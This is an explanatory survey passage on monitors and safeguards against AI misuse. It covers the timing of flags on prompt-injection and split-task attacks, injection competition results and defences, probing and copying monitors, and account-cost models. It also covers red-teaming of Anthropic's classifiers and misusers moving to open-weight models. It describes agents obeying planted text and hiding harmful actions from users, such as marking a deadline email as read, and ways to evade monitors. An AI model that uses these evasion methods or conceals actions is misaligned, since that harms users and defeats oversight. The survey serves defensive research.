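The window had a median length of two messages for injection and 10 for split tasks, yet the monitors timed their flags much better on injection. An injected agent changes course at one step, so the suspicious behaviour starts when the window does, whereas a split task becomes suspicious gradually. The researchers inspected 21 early flags. Of these, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or searching for a target's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was unjustified.

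Some of the poor timing also comes from how the test counts timely flags. The monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers ignored its scores on messages the agent had not written, its share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%.

Other parts of the method make the monitors look better than they would be in use. The researchers chose the best threshold using the same benign transcripts they used to measure false positives. When they set the threshold on separate transcripts, the rate of timely flags on split tasks fell from 43% to about 26% for the monitor that judged the latest action.

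The simulated transcripts have their own limits. Gemma 4 wrote all the endings and, on split tasks, invented the tool results. A language model also labelled the message where harm began on the split tasks. A model from another company labelled 40 of these transcripts and chose exactly the same message in 27. For injections, the researchers accepted a harmful ending only if the agent named the attacker's target or said it was following the planted instruction. A real agent might follow the instruction without saying so, which would give a monitor less evidence. All the injections used one published type of attack.

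Pramod and colleagues tested an automated attacker that could reword a transcript but not change the agent's actions. The attacker had up to five tries at each transcript and, for either kind of attack, evaded the monitors on at most five of 40. Someone attacking a live system could also try to change the agent's actions, so this result is weak evidence about real attacks.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

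Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which could give a monitor an earlier warning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tests this by stopping agents partway through their reasoning and letting them continue several times from that point. In 33 cases on simulated banking tasks, the agent obeyed a prompt injection in every continuation from the halfway point, so it was already set to obey by then. Two weak monitors both gave low scores to nine of these cases, even though the reasoning in seven of the nine had discussed the injection.

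Strong monitors picked up most of the available evidence. In nine of 15 cases that they missed early on, the agent had not mentioned the injection in the first 30% of its reasoning, so the evidence was not there yet. Checking the reasoning can therefore give some early warning, but the monitor still has to check the action that follows.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to redirect agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used text-based tools, worked on code or operated a computer through screenshots. In the coding scenarios, the planted text was in project files and comments. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

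The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the participants were running out of attacks. Even 0.5% is a concern because an attacker who finds text that works can put it where many agents will read it.

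Attackers in the competition had more help than they normally would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models have since replaced many of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty against production agents, which should be closer to real use.

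The harmful actions in the competition often resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an agent sorting emails marked a message about an important contract deadline as read, so the user would miss it. Marking an email as read is usually harmless, so a monitor that judges actions would need information about what this user wanted. It also could not rely on the agent's final report for an account of what happened.

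### Marking text and training the agent

A developer can try to stop the agent from obeying an injection instead of trying to catch it. One method is to mark outside text so that the model treats it as information, not instructions. Another, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instructions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that StruQ requires retraining the model, which may be impossible for a business that rents access to someone else's model.

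The model still reads everything as language, so a label does not force it to ignore the labelled text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markings useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at following instructions. The competition found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance, which suggests that this greater susceptibility is not inevitable.

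Developers can also train agents on successful prompt injections, but more examples do not always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent trained on 7,132 working attacks was easier to redirect than one trained on 4,282. The larger set probably contained more versions of the same few attacks. The researchers' method, PIPETTE, rewards variety in the attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark then worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 especially vulnerable tasks.

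The same experiments show that if a detector simply discards suspicious documents, an attacker who fails to redirect the agent can still keep it from finishing most of its tasks. Under one attack, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of users' tasks because the detector had discarded data the agent needed.

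### Limiting what outside text can trigger

A stronger approach is to assume that planted text may fool a model and to limit what can happen next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and can only return values, such as a date or a summary.

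Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice and email the summary to her accountant. The privileged model plans those steps before anyone opens the invoice, so text planted in the invoice cannot add a step that sends her files to a stranger. The planted text could still give a false amount or a fraudulent bank account number. The system can limit this risk by labelling each piece of data with its source and restricting how the agent uses it. For example, it could refuse to pay any account number that came from an email. CaMeL and Fides both track data in this way.

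These limits cause problems when a user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list from a colleague. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. The method also does not stop a misuser who types or uploads his own request, because the system treats him as entitled to give instructions.

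### When the harm is in the answer

Judging actions works poorly when the harm lies in the information the model provides. If someone asks a chatbot how a toxin works, the model's only action is to answer, whether the user is a student or someone planning a poisoning. Pramod and colleagues tested only agents that act through tools.

The provider then has to check the content of the answer. An output classifier can do this whichever channel the question came through, so it may catch a request that the input monitor could not read. It has to cover every form of reply, because a classifier that checks only the chat window will miss an answer in a spreadsheet or an image. Output classifiers will also have trouble detecting a harmful task split across several requests, because each answer may be harmless on its own.

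Prompt injection can also cause harm through an assistant's answers. An assistant that has stored an injected false claim about a supplier may give its user bad purchasing advice months later. A monitor that checks only the assistant's actions would miss this, since the user asked for advice and the assistant gave it. To catch the problem, the monitor would have to verify the claim or have a record that it came from an untrusted source.

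## Probing a monitor to learn what it blocks

Each kind of evasion described so far works on some monitors and fails on others. A misuser usually has to send test requests, or probes, to find out which kinds work on a particular monitor. The misuser mainly wants to know whether a probe gets through, and may have no use for the AI system's answer to it.

### What a refusal reveals

When a monitor visibly blocks one request and allows another, the attacker learns something about where the boundary lies. How much he learns depends on how uncertain he was beforehand. If he expected a block with probability *b*, the verdict gives him on average

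−*b* log<sub>2</sub> *b* − (1 − *b*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *b*)

bits of information. An attacker who thought a block was as likely as not gains one bit, while one who was 99% sure of a block gains about 0.08. Twenty one-bit verdicts are enough in principle to pick out one possibility from about a million. Real probing is far less efficient, because nobody has a tidy list of everything a monitor might be doing. But a provider that blocks requests in plain view can't expect to keep the boundary secret from someone who can go on asking.

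Many systems reveal more than whether a request was blocked. An error message might name the rule that the request broke, and a monitor that stops an answer halfway shows roughly which passage triggered it. Other refusals can mislead an attacker, because they may come from the model itself and so reveal nothing about the monitor.

### Trial and error, search and copying

In casual trial and error, someone rewords a refused request a few times and stops when he gets what he wanted. Most documented misusers who responded to refusals seem to have worked this way. They sent few probes and learned little about the monitor in general.

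A systematic search uses many more probes and records the results to find a reusable method, ideally a universal jailbreak. Both attackers and developers can automate this search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks.

An attacker could also train a local copy of the monitor and test requests on it, where the provider can't see them or ban him. This would be a form of model stealing, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes as building a local clone that behaves like the original model.

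A useful copy of a monitor is hard to make. If a monitor flags 0.05% of traffic, a copy that allowed everything would match its decisions 99.95% of the time and be worthless. The copy has to be accurate near the boundary between what the monitor flags and what it allows, so the attacker needs many probes there, where they are most likely to draw attention. The copy also can't reproduce evidence the attacker lacks, such as the provider's records of other accounts, and it goes out of date when the provider retrains the monitor. None of the misuse cases described earlier involved a copied monitor.

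### How many accounts a search uses up

Suppose each probe has an independent probability *p* of getting the attacker's account banned. An account then lasts 1/*p* probes on average, and a search that needs *Q* probes uses about *Qp* accounts. With 10,000 probes and a 1% chance of a ban per probe, each account lasts about 100 probes and the search uses about 100 accounts.

Better detection of probing raises *p*. Linking accounts also helps the provider, because one ban can then close several accounts. If each ban closes *L* accounts and each account costs *c* to replace, the search costs about *QpLc*. The table uses an invented price of $20 per account.

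| Chance of a ban per probe | Accounts closed per ban | Accounts used by 10,000 probes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | $200 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 5% | 1 | 500 | $10,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 2,500 | $50,000 |

No single measure in the table makes the search very expensive for a criminal group, but the effects of combined measures multiply. The effects of the attacker's countermeasures also multiply. Free trials and stolen keys can bring *c* close to zero, and an attacker who learns to send less suspicious probes lowers *p*.

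The provider can't raise *p* for attackers alone. If every suspicious-looking request carried a 1% chance of a ban, a toxicologist who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of losing her account.

### Detecting runs of similar requests

Defences against probing have a longer history in image recognition, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier gets it wrong. If he can't inspect the classifier, he has to send it a long series of nearly identical pictures. Earlier defences judged each picture separately. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries so that the defender could detect such a series.

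*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains the rule. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub> be the stored queries and *D* a measure of how much two queries differ. The system treats a new query *x* as part of an attack if its average distance from the stored ones is below a threshold τ:

(1/*k*) Σ *D*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) < τ.

It can then reject the query or ban the account.

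Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed a new kind of attack to get past defences like their own. *Blacklight* (2020) identified another weakness in their detector, which cleared its memory after each detection and caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. Blacklight's own detector reduced the success rate of the best attacks of the time to as little as 0%. In 2023, however, Feng and colleagues concluded that such stateful defences were not yet secure. The 0% was measured against existing attacks, and attackers could design new ones.

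The comparison is harder with language because two requests can mean the same thing but share hardly any words. Brown and colleagues built a cross-account monitor that compares meanings instead of words, which let it catch people retrying variants of a failed jailbreak.

Honest users repeat themselves too. A company's software may send the same template thousands of times a day with a different customer's name in it, and programmers resend requests that failed. Repeated blocks are better evidence of probing than repetition alone, because a monitor is less likely to block an honest user by mistake many times than once. But wrongful blocks aren't spread randomly across users, and a toxicologist who asks about poisons for work might easily get ten.

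### Limiting feedback and delaying bans

A provider can also make each probe less informative, for example by showing the same message for every refusal, whichever safeguard caused it. If this doubled the number of probes a search needed, it would double the number of accounts used, just as doubling *p* would. But honest users would not know whether to reword the request, apply for verified access or report a fault. OpenAI chose to be more open with GPT-5.6. It made the cyber safeguards on the largest model much stricter, and because they can hinder honest users, it lets people easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. This also makes it easier for an attacker to recognise a block.

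Delaying a ban hides which request caused it and gives investigators time to find connected accounts, but it also lets the attacker keep probing. If each account in the earlier example could send another 100 probes before its ban took effect, accounts would last 200 probes on average, and the search would use about 50 of them instead of 100. A sensible compromise is to block dangerous answers immediately and delay only the ban, though the attacker can still learn from the blocks.

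### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers invite outsiders to attack their monitors, a practice known as red-teaming, to test the monitors against people who adapt. Anthropic has published detailed results from several rounds of red-teaming.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one classifier for requests and another for answers. They began with a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote examples of each kind. The team added translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak, then trained the classifiers on the results. The answer classifier updates its score with every token and can stop the model partway through an answer.

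The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a method that worked on all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

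The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have put it into service. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the participants had attacked the prototype, not the improved version. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' attacks on classifiers built with the improved method, fewer succeeded, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new classifiers.

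For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic's post about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives two reasons why participants had an easier task than real attackers would. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers if it found a weakness.

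### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. These methods also made the model less capable. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This gap between the attacks is worrying because it suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

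The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This took more compute, so they added a first-stage classifier that uses less. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, as in the safeguards on Claude Opus 5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

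Red-teamers attacked all four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk find if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk finds | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
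| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version uses much less computing, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the fall is only about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

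The final version also had the lowest rate of high-risk finds, but there were few finds. If it were no better than the two-stage cascade, and every query had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 queries would produce one find or none about 48% of the time. At the oldest design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The red-teaming took an estimated 1,736 hours. The team had changed some of the questions and rewards since the earliest rounds, which also makes the versions harder to compare.

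Better evidence supports combining different kinds of monitors. If two monitors each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but if they missed the same attacks, the second monitor would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors' scores on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier stopped the most attacks, but it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

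### Patching and bug bounties

Even a successful search helps the attacker less if the provider soon fixes the weakness. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the problem and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

Many reports come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen, and these led to engineering changes, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers. A narrow patch may not stop close variants of an attack, but a broad one may block more honest requests. After its work with government testers revealed one weakness, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to address the whole class.

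A monitor can have weaknesses outside its classifier. One report on the 2025 prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error. The error, which retraining the classifier would not have fixed, let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Providers can't patch weaknesses they don't know about, so some pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000 for the later rounds. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The jailbreak had to get the model to answer five questions without triggering moderation, so the bounty tested the moderation as well as the model's willingness to answer.

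To run a bounty, a provider must let strangers probe its monitor, and some of them may want the access for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted only queries from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Rewards also affect what people look for. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers that had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive. Someone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the reward may not report it.

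### What an unbroken monitor proves

If none of *n* people breaks a monitor, the share of similar people who could is probably below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 183 active participants in the 2025 test, that limit is about 1.6%. The public demonstration, with one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, is consistent with that limit, although the systems and questions differed.

The limit doesn't apply to people with better skills or tools than the participants. The bounty on the two-stage cascade produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a full jailbreak in 198,000 queries against the final version is also only weak evidence that it is more robust than the oldest design. The oldest design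 yielded four jailbreaks that answered every question in 695,000 queries, and at that rate, 198,000 queries would yield none about 32% of the time.

Counting only universal jailbreaks can hide smaller failures. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a method answering only some of the ten questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Nine reports on the prototype did answer more than six of the questions in at least half the detail.

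Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that a novice needs reliable help with every step of a long process. In their illustrative model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so his chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is about 0.6%. The real chance could be higher, because he could retry failed steps. An expert who lacked a single fact would need only one answer. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore better evidence of protection against novices than against experts.

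Later tests of other systems have had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found no new universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards, but AISI found one for GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work, The Decoder reports. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

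## Switching to open-weight or less-monitored models

A misuser who can't get past a monitor can run an open-weight model on his own computer or move the task to a commercial service with weaker monitoring. This is called displacement. To the provider he left, it looks the same as deterrence, in which he gives up, because the harmful requests stop in both cases.

A misuser can also combine models instead of switching completely. He gives the guarded model the parts of the task that are difficult but look innocent, and uses an unguarded model for the rest.

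How much harm a provider prevents by blocking people depends on how many of them switch and how well they do afterwards. Suppose a misuser would succeed with probability *s*<sub>g</sub> on the guarded model and *s*<sub>o</sub> on the alternative, and that a share *d* of blocked misusers switch. If the monitor blocks every attempt, it reduces the success rate by

*s*<sub>g</sub> − *d* *s*<sub>o</sub>.

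The table shows how many successes this prevents per 100 misusers, if 60 of them would have succeeded on the guarded model.

| Share who switch | Alternative works 20% of the time | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 0 |

If all misusers switch to another model, monitoring reduces misuse by the extra help the guarded model would have given them over the alternative. In this example, monitoring achieves nothing only if they all switch and the alternative works equally well.

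### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, ICML 2025) tested pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that didn't. In some tests a person divided the task between the two models, and in others the weaker model did. The tasks included producing vulnerable code, hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images. The pairs succeeded much more often than either model alone, sometimes ten times as often, even though the capable model never had to produce anything malicious.

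A developer that tests only its own model can therefore underestimate the risk of releasing it. Suppose the new model completes 2% of a set of harmful tasks, a weak open-weight model completes 3%, and the two together complete 30%. Each model would look safe in its own test. Jones and colleagues conclude that red-teaming has to cover combinations of models. Developers would also have to repeat these tests as open-weight models improve.

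### The argument that monitoring is futile

If misusers can always go elsewhere, monitoring one provider's traffic may seem pointless. The argument has four premises:

1. A model without effective monitoring exists.
2. It is good enough for the misuser's task.
3. He can find it and run it.
4. Moving to it costs him little.

If a misuser is determined enough to switch to another model, the argument goes, blocking him on one provider's model won't prevent the harm. This has to be judged task by task, because it could hold for a phishing gang but fail for someone trying to alter a virus.

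AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The model's refusal training remains, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards running. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block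 work on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time since closed models first reached the level that open ones have now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates, including an average lag of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. The most recent cyber estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October. The table's CAISI figures are based on the release dates of the models CAISI judged similar.

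| Source | Open-weight models | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

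Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. In AISI's own tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and has since narrowed.

AISI's range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is probably greater than seven months. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks had no active defenders.

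Open-weight models can lag closed ones by a short time and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but scored well below the best closed model at the time. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

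GLM-5.3 came much closer to one restricted model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months later, in August.

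In a November test by the evaluation company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins and OpenAI's best restricted model met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). The gap was wider when the attacker had to break into one company's network to reach another's, with the DeepSeek model meeting 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model meeting 27.

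These comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. According to the same analysis, some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

### What monitoring protects, and for how long

Monitoring mainly protects against misuse that the best closed models can assist with and open ones can't yet. If open models lag closed ones by six months, a task that monitored models first manage in January becomes possible without monitoring around July. By then the closed models can probably do other things that open ones can't, so monitoring stays useful, but for a changing set of tasks, each covered for only a few months.

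The protection lasts somewhat longer against people who have only an ordinary computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Much crime doesn't require a model near the frontier. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe, 2026) argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, but that a privately run agent could help them with many tasks at once. For crimes like these, premise 2 is already true or soon will be. It is much less certain for biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against inferring anything about other abilities from its results.

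### Running an open model, and who can watch

Large open-weight models are easy to download but hard to run. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a high-end consumer graphics card has. Many misusers would therefore have to settle for a smaller model or use someone else's computers.

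| Where the open model runs | Who could monitor the requests |
|---|---|
| The developer's own online service | The developer |
| Another company's hosted service | The hosting company |
| Rented computers that the misuser sets up himself | Normally nobody, though the owner knows who is paying |
| The misuser's own computers | Nobody |

Companies that host open models can use the same kinds of monitoring as OpenAI or Anthropic. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai says it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitors the model's work. Critics told them that such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

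Other hosts have a commercial reason to monitor less closely, since privacy is part of what they sell. Some offer zero data retention, which *How far behind are open models* says researchers use to keep their test questions secret. Without stored requests, those hosts can't detect a task split over several days. A misuser needs only one lenient host, so stricter monitoring by the others may send him to that one.

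Monitoring by hosts probably works best against people who can use a website but can't set up a model on rented machines. Setting one up is getting easier because an AI system can help, and a request for that help contains nothing harmful.

### What it costs to move

Switching to an open-weight model often saves money. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vals paid $2 to $3 per attempt with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

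Legitimate customers are already switching to open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. A bank has staff to manage the switch, but a criminal may not need any, since renting a hosted model may involve little more than opening an account.

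Switching still takes time, lowers the quality of the output and requires learning new tools. These drawbacks seem to matter, because many of the misusers in Anthropic's reports stayed with Claude. They rotated accounts, stole API keys or argued with the model when it refused, though they could have downloaded a free one. Some presumably wanted the best model, and others may never have looked for an alternative. But the published cases overrepresent people who persisted, so they don't show whether most misusers would stay.

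### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

Even if open models eventually match each closed model, defenders can use the months in between. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is better evidence for delay than for monitoring, because Anthropic created the delay by restricting access to the model. A monitor on a public model would give defenders the same time only if it stopped most attackers.

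Some of those vulnerabilities might have come to light anyway. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large US firms with access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more relative to 26 large firms from other countries. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms, so they may already have been improving faster.

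Finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned public fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps most where updates are quick, and may do little for a hospital that takes months to update its software.

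People also disagree about how much damage the delay prevents. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and several reported hacks followed in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He expects more attacks and expensive repairs rather than a sudden new level of harm.

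The October disclosures are not enough to determine what the open release changed. Defenders use these models too, so more disclosures could mean that more flaws are getting fixed. Measuring the effect would require a count of actual break-ins, with evidence of which model the attackers used.

### Common standards

If developers and hosts adopted similar safeguards, a misuser would have fewer less-monitored models to switch to. Developers of open-weight models have to apply these safeguards before release, because they can't add monitoring to copies that other people already have.

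Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave vetted security partners access in the meantime, then published the weights for anyone to use. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, but the delay suggests that a company committed to open release will accept some limits, which a common standard could extend.

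US rules had not closed the gap in strictness between closed and open models by August. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). A standard that binds only closed models could widen the gap and push more misusers to open ones.

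Banning Chinese open models in the United States would be a poor substitute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that such a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to defend itself after US models proved unusable for the job. Criminals who already had the weights could ignore the ban.

### How often misusers switch

Published cases show that some misusers switch to open-weight or less-monitored models, but not how often this happens. The clearest case is that of the Telegram attacker in the Cisco Talos study, who moved to an uncensored model after a long series of refusals from the first model.

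Researchers could use logs from attackers' own computers to estimate how often attackers switch models after a refusal, if the logs covered every model each attacker used. For each refusal, they would record whether the attacker gave up, tried the same model again or switched to another. If 20 of 100 refused attackers switched, the true rate for similar people would probably be between 13% and 29%. The rate could be quite different for people careful enough not to expose their logs.

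Sudden changes in access offer another way to measure switching. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) discussed whether customers would move to GLM-5.2. Companies that host open models could check whether misuse of those models rose at the same time. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so a rise might reflect the new model's abilities rather than the suspension.

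A cleaner test would use a monitoring change that affects only one type of misuse. Suppose a provider tightens its cyber monitor and blocks 1,000 more harmful requests a week. If hosts of open models then detect 300 more harmful cyber requests a week, while the fraud requests they detect stay level, up to about 30% of the blocked activity may have moved to those hosts. The count would not include activity that moved to private computers.

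## Raising the attacker's cost as the goal of monitoring

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the AI Security Institute reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have. All of these systems fail a standard that requires stopping every attacker, so that standard can't be used to distinguish a weak monitor from a strong one.

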